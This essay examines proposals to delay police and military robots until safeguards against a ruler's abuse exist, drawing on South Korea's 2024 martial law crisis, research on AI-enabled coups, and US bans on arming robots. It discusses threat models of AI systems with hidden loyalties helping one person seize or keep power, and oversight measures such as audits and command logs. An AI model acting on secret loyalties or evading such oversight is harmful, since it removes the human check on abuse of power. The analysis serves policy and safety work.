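# Slowing police and military robots to gain time for safeguards

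## Why human police and soldiers limit a ruler, and what robots would change

Rulers impose their will through police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Robots that could do the same work might not refuse. One idea in AI governance is therefore to delay the domestic deployment of such robots, meaning their use by police, border forces, a national guard or the military against a country's own population, until safeguards against abuse exist. Few authors defend the argument as a whole. Most of its parts come from separate debates about AI-enabled coups, police robots and autonomous weapons, and many people in those debates are worried about other problems, such as wrongful shootings or violations of the laws of war.

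Human enforcers are the police officers and soldiers who carry out a government's orders by force and who can refuse, stall or report those orders. An autonomous coercive system is a robot or drone that can threaten, restrain, injure or kill people with little or no human direction of each act. The term covers a machine that an officer sends to clear a square if the machine itself selects whom to strike, but not a drone whose pilot decides on every shot.

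### How dependence on people limits a ruler

A president who wants to close a parliament needs other people to do it. The order passes from a minister to a general and on down to the people at the door, and any of them can refuse. They can also stall, which is less dangerous for them, by asking for clarification, arriving late, or doing the job badly. Some may leak the order to lawmakers or the press. In the worst case for the ruler, they defect and take their weapons with them.

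Much of the restraint that soldiers and police place on a ruler comes before anyone gives an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies. The report's explanation is that soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. An officer who joins a plot and finds that his colleagues have not joined goes to prison, so he stays out, and a leader who foresees this does not ask him. This also makes the check hard to measure, because an order that nobody dared to give leaves no record.

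Human enforcers do not reliably side with the law, though. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar put the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at over 200, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if they could keep other units from intervening. Dependence on soldiers limits the power of one person acting alone, but it does not guarantee democracy.

### South Korea, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, accusing the opposition of anti-state activities. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if parliament, the National Assembly, demands it, so the operation depended on troops and police keeping lawmakers out of the chamber, or removing them, before enough had gathered to vote. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the army's special forces command and others to break down the door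 and pull out the people inside. According to the ruling, translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, he also telephoned the police chief six times, and his defence minister had military counterintelligence look for the Speaker and 14 party leaders so that they could be arrested.

The clearest refusal came from Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an air controller whose permission the troop helicopters needed to cross Seoul. According to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), a column by a law scholar at Seoul National University, he turned down the first request at 22:46 because the callers would not say clearly what the flight was for, and then turned down two more. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that at 01:02, 190 lawmakers, including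 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers had 82 minutes at the building before the vote, and would have had about two hours without Kim's refusals. The margin was not large, though it is impossible to know whether the extra time would have been enough to stop the vote.

Officers on the ground resisted more quietly. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) recounts that the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition in his possession and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki was ordered to drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd, but he did little of either. Won reports that soldiers fired no shots at citizens that night.

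Other officers objected on legal grounds. When the counterintelligence commander ordered a seizure of the election commission's servers, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six other members of her office told him it would be unlawful. Troops went anyway, but according to a lawmaker's account in The Korea Times (2024), they dawdled, eating instant noodles at a convenience store, and removed nothing. The Constitutional Court found, however, that soldiers at the commission took duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a legal officer at the army's 1st Corps, advised that the order to set up a joint military and police situation room was illegal. The corps sent no troops, though others did.

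Later prosecutions have complicated several of these stories. Won counts Colonel Cho Sung-hyun among the heroes for telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge towards the Assembly, and in September 2025 the defence ministry named him among 11 service members for commendation, The Asia Business Daily reported. In August 2026 a special prosecution team indicted him for insurrection. According to the prosecutors' timeline, reported by the Seoul daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, Cho told a battalion commander at about 01:04 that everyone inside had to come out, and some 20 minutes later changed this to an order to wait. By then the Assembly had voted. An earlier special counsel had declined to charge him over the same conduct, judging that he had stalled and then refused. Cho's defence is that he took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately stayed passive, according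 to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. The team that indicted Cho also indicted Hong Jang-won, Jung (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree. Hong, a deputy head of the intelligence service, had declined Yoon's request to help with the arrests and later made the request public.

General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, is another mixed case. Days after the crisis, he said he had received the order to remove lawmakers but had not passed it on, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). In September 2026 a Seoul court nonetheless sentenced him to nine years in prison, the lightest of five sentences for commanders who had sent troops that night, The Korea Times reported in *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). An officer may obey an order to deploy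 but refuse an order to drag people out. If that is typical, soldiers limit a ruler only late and in part. The evidence for this limit does not depend on any one officer's motives, because the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

Why did they hold back? Amnesty International credits decades of accountability, above all the trials over the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. A lawmaker quoted in Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) described the troops as "soft-pedaling" their orders, and Semafor suggested that they may have had the prosecution of earlier coup participants in mind. If so, part of the check is plain fear of prison, which has no hold on a machine. Formal rules seem to have played a smaller part: in June 2026 the defence ministry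 was still reviewing ways to let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them, according to Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*

Many enforcers obeyed. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, did not help with the arrests, but he ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, and some lawmakers had to climb fences to get in. The Constitutional Court removed him from office for it a year later (Associated Press, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025). A clearer example came in January 2025, a month after the failed declaration, when the Presidential Security Service, Yoon's official bodyguard, used barricades to stop investigators from arresting him at the presidential residence. Yoon was sentenced to seven years in prison for obstructing the arrest and related offences, and the sentence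 became final in July 2026 (The Korea Herald, *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*). The appeals court had said that he treated the guards as if they were private forces (Song, *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years*, 2026). Within about five weeks, then, much of Yoon's army had stalled on his orders and his bodyguard had complied. The strength of the check depends on who receives the order, and the worry about robots is that they could make a whole army as compliant as the bodyguard.

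### What loyal machines would change

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace human personnel with systems loyal to a single person. A leader has to earn the allegiance of human staff and can lose it, whereas developers could train AI systems to be loyal. In the armed forces, this would mean fully replacing soldiers with drones and robots that follow the orders of one person or a small group. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be less effective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

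They do not think this would happen by default. They expect pressure to make such systems follow the law, especially in the military, but argue that this pressure could fail in several ways. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to ask that the machines obey him. Designers will find it hard to specify what a system should do when an order conflicts with the law, or when two authorities disagree about what the law is. A war scare could shorten testing. In one scenario in the Forethought report, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. That gap could matter later even if nobody is planning a coup when the military buys the robots.

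Suppose software had controlled the airspace over Seoul that night. If it had checked only that the request came from a valid military command, it would have let the helicopters through at 22:46. If it had also required a stated purpose, it would have held them back, as Kim did, no matter who was on duty. Automation can keep the check, but it moves the decision to whoever writes the rules, long before the crisis, and that person may be the ruler or someone the ruler appoints.

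*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress might bring, makes a similar point about rulers already in office. Even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon or overthrow them. A dictator with an automated army and police force of drones and robots could suppress an uprising without the coalition. Loyal machines could therefore help a ruler keep power permanently, as well as help someone seize it. The passage is brief and adds little independent support, since it refers the reader to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for more.

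Robotic enforcement means that a government could impose its orders on a population without the cooperation of human enforcers. A large robot fleet would not be enough if it needed thousands of technicians to charge and repair it, because technicians can also refuse. However, a ruler would not need to automate the whole army. If a few battalions have been enough for coups in the past, a few battalions of obedient robots might be too, provided the human units stayed in barracks.

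No observed case supports this argument, which rests on history and assumed future abilities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say the dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of their day. They also describe ways to gain power without using government robots, including surveillance and propaganda by loyal AI in the civil service, and a company secretly building its own force.

### The safeguard window

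Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a stricter standard, which requires AI to reach at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Neither definition requires the physical ability to arrest someone, so AGI could exist for some time while the state still needed people to make arrests. The safeguard window is the time between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of robotic enforcement, when safeguards can still be set up. The argument for delay is that governments could lengthen this window.

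There are decent reasons to expect such an interval. Once a program exists, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A robot needs motors, batteries and a factory. Someone also has to test it among real people, fund it, train a unit to use it, and repair it. To replace a police force of 100,000 officers, a government would need at least tens of thousands of machines, with spares. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where reasoning and simulation suffice, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. They do not apply this to police robots, but field trials on a crowded street seem much more like slow experiments.

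The interval could still be short. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that robots need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks, but think that AI that automates software and hardware research might bring many capabilities at around the same time. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could push this below $1. Coercion also does not require humanoids. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so someone could perhaps build them quickly and in secret. Such drones could terrorise a population. Running a country also involves searching people, arresting them and guarding prisoners, but a ruler may not need robots that can do all of these if the threat is frightening enough.

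At the end of 2026, police robots are a long way from replacing human officers. Most are unarmed and remotely controlled by an officer, who can still refuse an order. They carry cameras into buildings, handle suspected bombs, or watch a street from the air. Ground robots in Ukraine do more dangerous work, but against an opposing army. To rely on robots for enforcement, a government would need machines that can search a block of flats, tell a suspect from a neighbour, detain someone without killing them and hold a district for weeks, all without a large human staff. The human check on a ruler may weaken before such machines exist, since one operator with several robots replaces a squad in which any member might have objected.

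The safeguards people hope to have ready by then would mostly replace checks that human enforcers provide now. Developers could train military and police AI to refuse unlawful orders. Command rules could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges, so that no one person directs enough machines to stage a coup. Logs of orders and AI use, open to later review, could partly replace leaks, and legislatures and courts could hire their own technical staff to oversee the system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend versions of all these safeguards, as well as buying from several independent suppliers and auditing for hidden loyalties. They concede that it is hard to specify when an AI system should refuse an order, because it may have to act while the authorities still disagree about the law. Yoon's guards faced this problem in January 2025, when he maintained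 that the agency at the gate had no power to investigate insurrection. The Supreme Court did not finally reject that claim until eighteen months later.

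## The argument for delay, and how much time it would gain

The case for slowing police and military robots rests on six premises:

1. Rulers need human enforcers to impose their will on a population.
2. Sufficiently capable robots would end that need.
3. Adequate safeguards against abuse are possible, but they will not be ready by default.
4. Limits on police and military robots would postpone robotic enforcement.
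5. Governments, courts and developers would use the extra time to finish the safeguards.
6. The costs are bearable, and the restraint would hold.

Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance, independently of the others, would give all six together only a 26% chance. That figure understates the argument's strength a little, because most of the premises can be partly true. A short postponement still has some value, even if governments waste half of it. But the calculation helps explain how a person can worry a great deal about obedient robots and still doubt that delay is the answer. Several of the writers who come closest to making the argument hold roughly this view.

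### Who holds which parts of the argument

No published work seems to defend delaying police and military robots specifically to allow time to finish safeguards against a power grab. The closest match dates from 2013, when Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the UN Human Rights Council on "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for weapons that select and engage targets on their own. He warned that states could use them at home to suppress domestic enemies and demonstrations and terrorise the population. He also repeated a remark that robots neither question their commanders nor stage coups. That might reassure a government that fears its generals, but if the danger comes from the president, robots that don't question orders are a problem. Heyns urged all states to declare moratoria on producing, acquiring, deploying and using such weapons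 until a framework for them existed, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

But repression at home was a small part of Heyns's reasoning. He wrote much more about whether robots could tell a civilian from a fighter, who would be held responsible for an unlawful death, and whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone. A framework could settle all of these questions and still leave a president free to surround a parliament with accurate, well-tested robots.

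A year earlier, Human Rights Watch (2012) had described the danger of repression more vividly. It asked readers to imagine Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones programmed to kill protest leaders, or to fire on any group of more than five people. He would have an army that never refused an order. But it proposed a permanent remedy, a treaty banning offensive weapons that kill without human intervention. People who think no safeguard could make such an army acceptable have no reason to want extra time to build one.

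In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei accepts the premises about enforcers and robots but draws a different conclusion. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company that has supplied US defence and intelligence agencies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Yet he wants democracies to have AI weapons, "carefully and within limits", because he sees no other way to defeat autocracies, and he mentions the defence of Ukraine and Taiwan. For fully autonomous weapons he asks for "great caution", oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive, and no rush into use without proper safeguards. The last request is close to a condition on deployment, but he does not make it a rule, and it would still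 let governments develop and buy the weapons before the safeguards are ready.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) raises the same concerns as the organisation's report on AI-enabled coups. But it treats slower adoption as a drawback, arguing that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. It favours safeguards that barely reduce what the military can do or how fast it adopts AI. For autonomous weapons, these include geofencing (software that stops a weapon from working outside a permitted area), approval by several people, and a limit on how much autonomous force one person may command. All of these could apply from the day the robots are introduced.

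Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, published in the Dakota Digital Review, does call for slower deployment, but for a different reason, the risk of cyberattack. It urges the US Defense Department, state governments and key infrastructure companies to slow the deployment of AI that displaces human skill and decision-making, retire older stand-alone equipment more slowly, and keep training people in skills such as navigation. When an Afghan soldier turned on American troops, the damage stayed local, whereas a hacker could turn a whole system of drones at once. The author accepts that the military must take this risk where speed is critical.

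The ability to redirect every machine at once would also help a president who held the command codes. A delay meant to improve cyber security could reasonably end once the machines were hard to hack, but a machine that no outsider can hack may still obey an unlawful order from above. People worried about hackers and people worried about unlawful orders could therefore support the same delay but disagree about when it should end.

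### Why safeguards might come late

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could speed up technology much more than it speeds up human decisions, which is a general reason to expect safeguards to lag behind robots. The effect would be like slowing down every institution that does not accelerate. If technology moved ten times faster, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly in part because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. They add that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research.

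A Forethought post describes democratic oversight of military and police AI as "not on track to happen", because much of the work is secret, contracts often forbid AI companies to retain data from government use, and legislatures often lack access and capacity. The author has an interest in saying so, since the post invites people to work on these problems, but the obstacles are plausible. The post also gives a reason for optimism, which is that AI systems write out much of their reasoning and leave records, so other AI systems can check them more easily than an inspector can check what a general was thinking. If a legislature demanded such audits, they might come fairly quickly.

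It is less certain that adequate safeguards are possible. Forethought's author likes the idea of "law-following AI", which means training government systems to obey the law as well as their instructions, but lists basic questions that nobody has settled, such as which laws a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. The argument for delay depends on safeguards being hard to develop but feasible with a few more years of work. If these questions have no workable answer, delay only postpones the danger and a permanent ban makes more sense, while easy answers would leave little need for delay.

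### Slowing one technology and speeding up another

Slowing coercive robots while safeguards catch up would be a case of differential technological development, a principle the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), stressing that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. They also sorted protective technologies into those that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it. For example, a command log that nobody can erase would make police robots safer, equipment for jamming hostile drones would help a parliament defend itself, and a camera robot too weak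 to restrain anyone would replace one that could.

The principle is hard to apply to robots because the dangerous and useful versions share most of their technology. A humanoid that lifts patients needs much the same hands, balance and vision as one that restrains suspects. Slowing work on this shared technology would also delay care robots, so a government that wanted to avoid that could slow only the last few steps towards a police robot.

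It is also hard to know when to act, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can change a technology cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, budgets and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Dakota Digital Academy's article similarly warns that the choices made by the first generation of users of military automation tend to become hard to reverse.

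Delay helps with one half of this dilemma by stopping police forces from reorganising around robots before anyone has written the rules. But delay does not show what harm robots do, and a complete ban on use might prevent people from finding out. Small supervised trials with unarmed robots would be a compromise, letting courts and the public find faults while a force still had only a few of them.

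### What each kind of delay would postpone

A delay can apply to different stages. Heyns wanted a moratorium on at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use, according to a summary by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2013). For police and military robots, four targets for delay matter most.

| Target of the delay | What may continue | Work left when the delay ends |
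|---|---|---|
| Development of coercive robots | Civilian robotics | Design, trials, manufacture, purchase, training |
| Purchase by police and armed forces | Development, and sales to other buyers | Orders, delivery, training |
| Domestic deployment | Purchase, storage, training, use abroad | Moving the machines and switching them on |
| Arming | Patrols and searches by unarmed robots | Fitting weapons and adapting the software |

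A delay to development is the hardest to undo quickly because it leaves the most work still to be done. It is also the hardest to define, as the care-home robot illustrates. A delay to deployment is easy to define, but a government could comply with it while keeping a warehouse full of robots next to the capital.

Any of these delays postpones robotic enforcement only if it holds up the step that would otherwise finish last. A government needs capable machines in large numbers, people or other machines to maintain them, a command system, and perhaps weapons. Suppose capable machines will be ready in year six and fitting weapons takes three months. A ban on arming them would gain nothing if it ended in year five, but about two years if it ended in year eight. Similarly, if the technicians who charge and load the machines are the last people a government can replace, a limit on targeting software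 may not delay robotic enforcement.

A ban on arming robots would also not prevent coercion without weapons. In Seoul, the troops and police had to keep lawmakers out of a building, and a few hundred heavy, unarmed robots standing in the gateways could have done much of that. A ban would still make it harder to terrorise a population, but robots could replace human enforcers in some jobs.

### How an overhang would build up

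Overhang is capacity that builds up during a delay and that someone can use quickly once the delay ends or breaks down. Suppose a country stops its police and army from buying coercive robots but leaves the civilian market alone. Warehouses and care homes buy humanoids, and delivery companies buy drones. Manufacturers build factories to meet the demand, and the machines get cheaper. Owners also install improved software over the internet, so a robot that could only stack boxes when it left the factory may later climb stairs and steady a struggling patient. Then the delay expires, or a president suspends it in an emergency. The government buys or seizes the machines, installs different software and fits weapons to some of them. This might take months, whereas starting from nothing would have taken years.

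If a country had 500,000 civilian humanoids (an invented figure) and one in ten could do some police work, the government could obtain 50,000 machines without ordering any new ones. That is half the number of officers in a police force of 100,000.

But conversion might be much harder than this. A warehouse robot relies on level floors, nearby chargers and often its manufacturer's servers. Nobody has trained it to tell a suspect from a bystander, and the manufacturer could refuse to supply new software. Small drones would need fewer changes if they only had to frighten a crowd rather than arrest people.

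An overhang also makes the change more abrupt. Without a delay, police would probably start with a few clumsy machines, and early mistakes would lead to court cases and better rules. After a long delay, the first police robots might be capable and numerous. Limits on the parts that civilian robots lack, such as software for restraining people or links to a military command system, would reduce the overhang by leaving more work to do after the delay.

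### Whether anyone would use the time

The record so far is not encouraging. When Heyns reported in 2013, the weapons he worried about were mostly still to come, so states had years to agree on rules even without the moratorium he proposed. Eleven years later there was still no treaty, and Human Rights Watch (2024) was recalling his proposal in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. South Korea had a much stronger reason to hurry after its martial law crisis, yet eighteen months later its defence ministry was still reviewing rules on when soldiers could object to an order.

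Delay could worsen this by making the problem seem less pressing. An article on Tech Policy Press argues that concern about autonomous military AI can create the political conditions for oversight, and that work on safeguards may lack urgency without a shared understanding of the risks. If a delay keeps robots off the streets, legislators have less reason to spend time on safeguards such as command logs.

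On the other hand, some opportunities to pass safeguards recur. Forethought points out that the US Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and that adding AI rules to these is easier than passing a separate law. A two-year delay would give Congress two more chances to do so. Scandals also create opportunities, and a longer delay makes it more likely that one occurs in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy's view that a 24-hour deadline in the Cuban missile crisis would have led to a much riskier course. But the people around President Kennedy were already trying to reach a decision. Extra time probably does less for a parliament that has not started working on safeguards.

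### What two years would gain in an invented example

Suppose that safeguards will be finished between year 4 and year 10, and that robotic enforcement will arrive between year 3 and year 9. Every moment within each range is equally likely, and the two dates are independent. These numbers are invented only to show how the parts of the argument interact.

The possible pairs of dates form a square, with the safeguard date along one side and the robot date along the other. Each side is six years long, so the area is 36, and every point in the square is equally likely. Safeguards come first only if the robots arrive after year 4 and the safeguards are finished between year 4 and that arrival. These points form a triangle with two sides of five years and an area of 5 × 5 / 2 = 12.5. The chance that safeguards come first is therefore 12.5 / 36, or about 35%.

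A two-year delay means the robots arrive between years 5 and 11. The cases in which they come before the safeguards then form a triangle with an area of 12.5 out of 36, so the safeguards have a 65% chance of coming first. If the delay also makes the work less urgent and the safeguards take a year longer, both arrive between years 5 and 11, and that chance is 50%. If the safeguards are not slowed, but converting civilian robots to police or military use cuts the delay to six months, the robots arrive between years 3.5 and 9.5. The cases in which the safeguards come first then form a triangle with sides of 5.5 years and an area of 15.125, so their chance of coming first is 42%.

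| Case | Safeguards finished | Robotic enforcement arrives | Safeguards first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Years 4–10 | Years 3–9 | 35% |
| Two-year delay | Years 4–10 | Years 5–11 | 65% |
| Two-year delay, safeguards a year slower | Years 5–11 | Years 5–11 | 50% |
| Delay cut to six months | Years 4–10 | Years 3.5–9.5 | 42% |
| Delay cut to six months, safeguards a year slower | Years 5–11 | Years 3.5–9.5 | 28% |

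The last row combines the two problems, and the result is worse than no delay at all. The time gained is how long the robots are postponed minus how long the safeguards are postponed, so a delay that sets the safeguards back more than the robots does harm, even if everyone complies with it.

Delay can also help when robotic enforcement still arrives before safeguards are finished, because it shortens the gap between them. Without delay, the country has robotic enforcement but no finished safeguards for an average of about 19 months, counting cases where safeguards come first as zero. The full two-year delay would reduce this average to about 7 months if it had no side effects.

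The assumption that the robots and the safeguards arrive at independent times matters a lot, and it may be wrong, because faster AI might bring forward both the robots and the tools for auditing them. If safeguards were always finished exactly one year after the robots arrived, a six-month delay would never be enough, but a two-year delay always would be. If the two dates are closely linked, a short delay may be nearly worthless even if a slightly longer one would be very valuable.

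### Three other ways to gain time

In the example, finishing the safeguards a year sooner raises the chance from 35% to 50%, just as delaying robots by a year does, but the police and army give up nothing. Forethought's proposals mostly take this approach. They include logs of government AI use, automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies, protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress, and more audit capacity at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. This looks like the better first choice, but some safeguards are hard to speed up. Auditors can be hired quickly with more money, but money does little to speed up a constitutional court, and the executive may obstruct logs that could incriminate it.

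Another option is to build safeguards into the robots, for example by making police robots reliably refuse unlawful orders, so that both arrive together. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* describes a difficulty with this. Governments promise that humans will control military AI, and a machine that can refuse orders conflicts with that promise. The flaws that make a machine carry out an order badly could also make it refuse a lawful one. Whoever controls the software could also remove the refusals shortly before ordering a coup, which is not possible with a human officer like Colonel Kim in Seoul. Built-in safeguards therefore still need outside controls on who can change the software, and those take time to set up.

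Slowing AI as a whole would delay robots along with much else. In January 2026 Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian countries would continue even if all companies in democracies stopped. He thought a small slowdown was possible. Democracies could deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, which might hold them back for a few years, and use part of that lead to develop AI more carefully. He thinks this could gain a few years at most, because autocracies would eventually build their own chips.

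A general slowdown might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it is a poorly targeted way to get safeguards in place before the robots. If it delayed both by two years, the chance in the example would stay at 35%. It would help only to the extent that safeguards depend on legislatures and courts, which it would not slow down, rather than on AI tools.

### Ending on a date or on a condition

In the 2013 debate, the ethicist Wendell Wallach argued in IEET's *Terminating the Terminator* that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons should have declared a five-year moratorium on deploying them. Heyns wanted moratoria to last until a framework existed. Wallach's moratorium would have ended around 2018 with no treaty in place, while Heyns's would still have been in force in 2024 if states had kept to it.

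Governments may accept a delay with a fixed end date more readily because they know what they are giving up. But manufacturers can time their factories for the final month, and officials who dislike the safeguards only have to wait. In the example, a two-year delay still leaves a 35% chance that the robots arrive before the safeguards, and a fixed-date delay would end on schedule even in those cases.

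A conditional delay lasts until the safeguards are ready. This gives police forces that want robots, and companies that want to sell them, a reason to help finish the safeguards, which could offset the loss of urgency. However, the length of the delay is uncertain. In the invented example, when robots would otherwise have arrived before the safeguards, the delay would have to last about two years and five months on average, and seven years at worst. The overhang and the temptation to break the rule would both grow throughout that time.

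A condition as vague as "adequate safeguards" would let a minister who favours the robots declare success early, or let opponents of all police robots withhold approval forever. A better condition would list things that an outsider can check, for example that a court can read the command logs, that independent testers have tried to make the robots obey unlawful orders, and that no single official can change the software. A legislature could also allow robots in stages, starting with unarmed search robots and adding machines that can detain people only after the command rules have worked in practice. A date could still be useful as a deadline for review, provided the limits stayed in force if the review found the safeguards unfinished.

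The Pentagon directive worked case by case. According to Stop Killer Robots' summary of his report, Heyns described it as "imposing a form of moratorium" because it held back development and fielding unless a weapon had gone through certain procedures. Approving weapons separately means the limits do not all end at once, but the department that wants a weapon also decides whether it has passed.

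## Bans on arming police robots and limits on buying them

American states and cities have considered two kinds of rule that could slow the adoption of police robots. A use ban forbids certain uses of a robot, such as arming it, no matter who owns it. A procurement limit bans or caps purchases by public bodies. Supporters mostly worry about wrongful killings, surveillance, or civilians with home-made weapons, so how well the rules would protect against a ruler with obedient robots depends on details that legislators chose for other reasons.

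### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and barricaded himself in a building. Police attached a bomb to a robot and used it to kill him, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Officers controlled the robot remotely and decided when to set off the charge, so the case offers little evidence about autonomy. It shows how quickly police can arm an unarmed robot, at least for one crude attack. *Police Robots*, a policy framework from the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, notes that no American police force had used a robot to kill anyone since.

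A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get a local governing body's approval to use certain military equipment, including drones, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, therefore had to vote on a policy for police robots in November 2022. The draft allowed officers to kill with a robot if lives were in imminent danger and other kinds of force would not do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed it, arguing that police gradually come to use equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday ones. EFF gave the example of military-grade Predator drones flying over protests.

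The supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November. On 6 December they reversed themselves and sent the question of deadly force back to a committee. Gizmodo attributed the reversal to fierce public backlash. Without AB 481, the police could have settled the matter internally, and the public might have learned of it only after a robot had killed someone. However, the board could change its mind again just as quickly, and after a mass shooting the public might press it to allow deadly force.

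### New York City's two proposals

New York's first proposal to ban armed police robots followed an outcry over an unarmed one. In February 2021 police took a 70-pound Boston Dynamics ground robot on an operation in the Bronx, and the next month council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced a bill. It was only fifteen lines long, according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. It would have barred the police department from using, or threatening to use, a robot armed with any weapon. It would also have banned using any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), which recommended the bill as a model for other cities. The second ban would have covered unarmed robots, which can be heavy enough to crush someone.

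The bill did not become law. Public anger led the police to end their contract with Boston Dynamics early, but a new mayor, Eric Adams, brought the robots back about two years later, in 2023.

In April 2026 another council member, Jennifer Gutierrez, proposed a ban with similar wording. Her bill is stricter in that it covers uses likely to cause any physical injury, not only death or serious injury, but it leaves out drones. CBS News reported that police policy already forbade arming robots and that the bill would make this permanent. Only the council, rather than a police commissioner, could then change the rule for ground robots.

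That is a large omission in New York. The opinion article *New York Mayor Eric Adams Built a Drone Dystopia* (Lee, 2026) describes heavy police investment in drones and flights over protests and public gatherings. The city has only a few robot dogs. If police there ever use machines to frighten crowds, they will probably start with the drones they already fly over protests.

### How the Massachusetts bill is written

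The most developed proposal is H.5444, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). It defines a robotic device as one that can move or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both. This covers drones and ground robots, whether controlled by an officer or by software. A 2021 New York State Senate bill also covered both kinds of control. It defined a robot as an object or system that "senses, processes and acts, to at least some degree", according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), a group that campaigns for states' rights.

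Such broad definitions prevent a police force from evading a ban by keeping a person at the controls, but they also treat robots that need an operator the same as those that don't. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a survey of the machines on the market, notes that they vary in how much they can do without human intervention. If human enforcers are to remain a check on a ruler, this difference matters at least as much as whether the robot has a gun.

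Under H.5444, a weapon is anything built to kill, injure or incapacitate people, or to threaten them with such harm. Firearms, explosives, chemical irritants and lasers all count, as do projectiles such as rubber bullets. North Dakota's ban on arming police drones is narrower. The 2015 bill originally covered all weapons, but legislators limited it to lethal ones after lobbying on behalf of the police. This left police free under state law to fit drones with stun guns or tear gas, and tear gas might be enough to stop 190 lawmakers from reaching a chamber.

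The Massachusetts ban applies to "any person" who knowingly makes, modifies, sells, possesses or operates an armed robot. A first offence carries up to five years in prison, and a convicted person must serve at least 18 months. The bill exempts the US Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard, and defence companies working under a Defense Department contract or a waiver from the state's attorney general. The attorney general may also grant waivers for education, entertainment, and technology that prevents others from arming robots.

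The text does not exempt other federal agencies, so an immigration agent who operated an armed robot in Boston would seem to be committing a crime. But a state can rarely prosecute federal officers for acts within their federal duties. The ban would therefore constrain local and state police much more reliably than it would constrain anyone who takes orders from the president.

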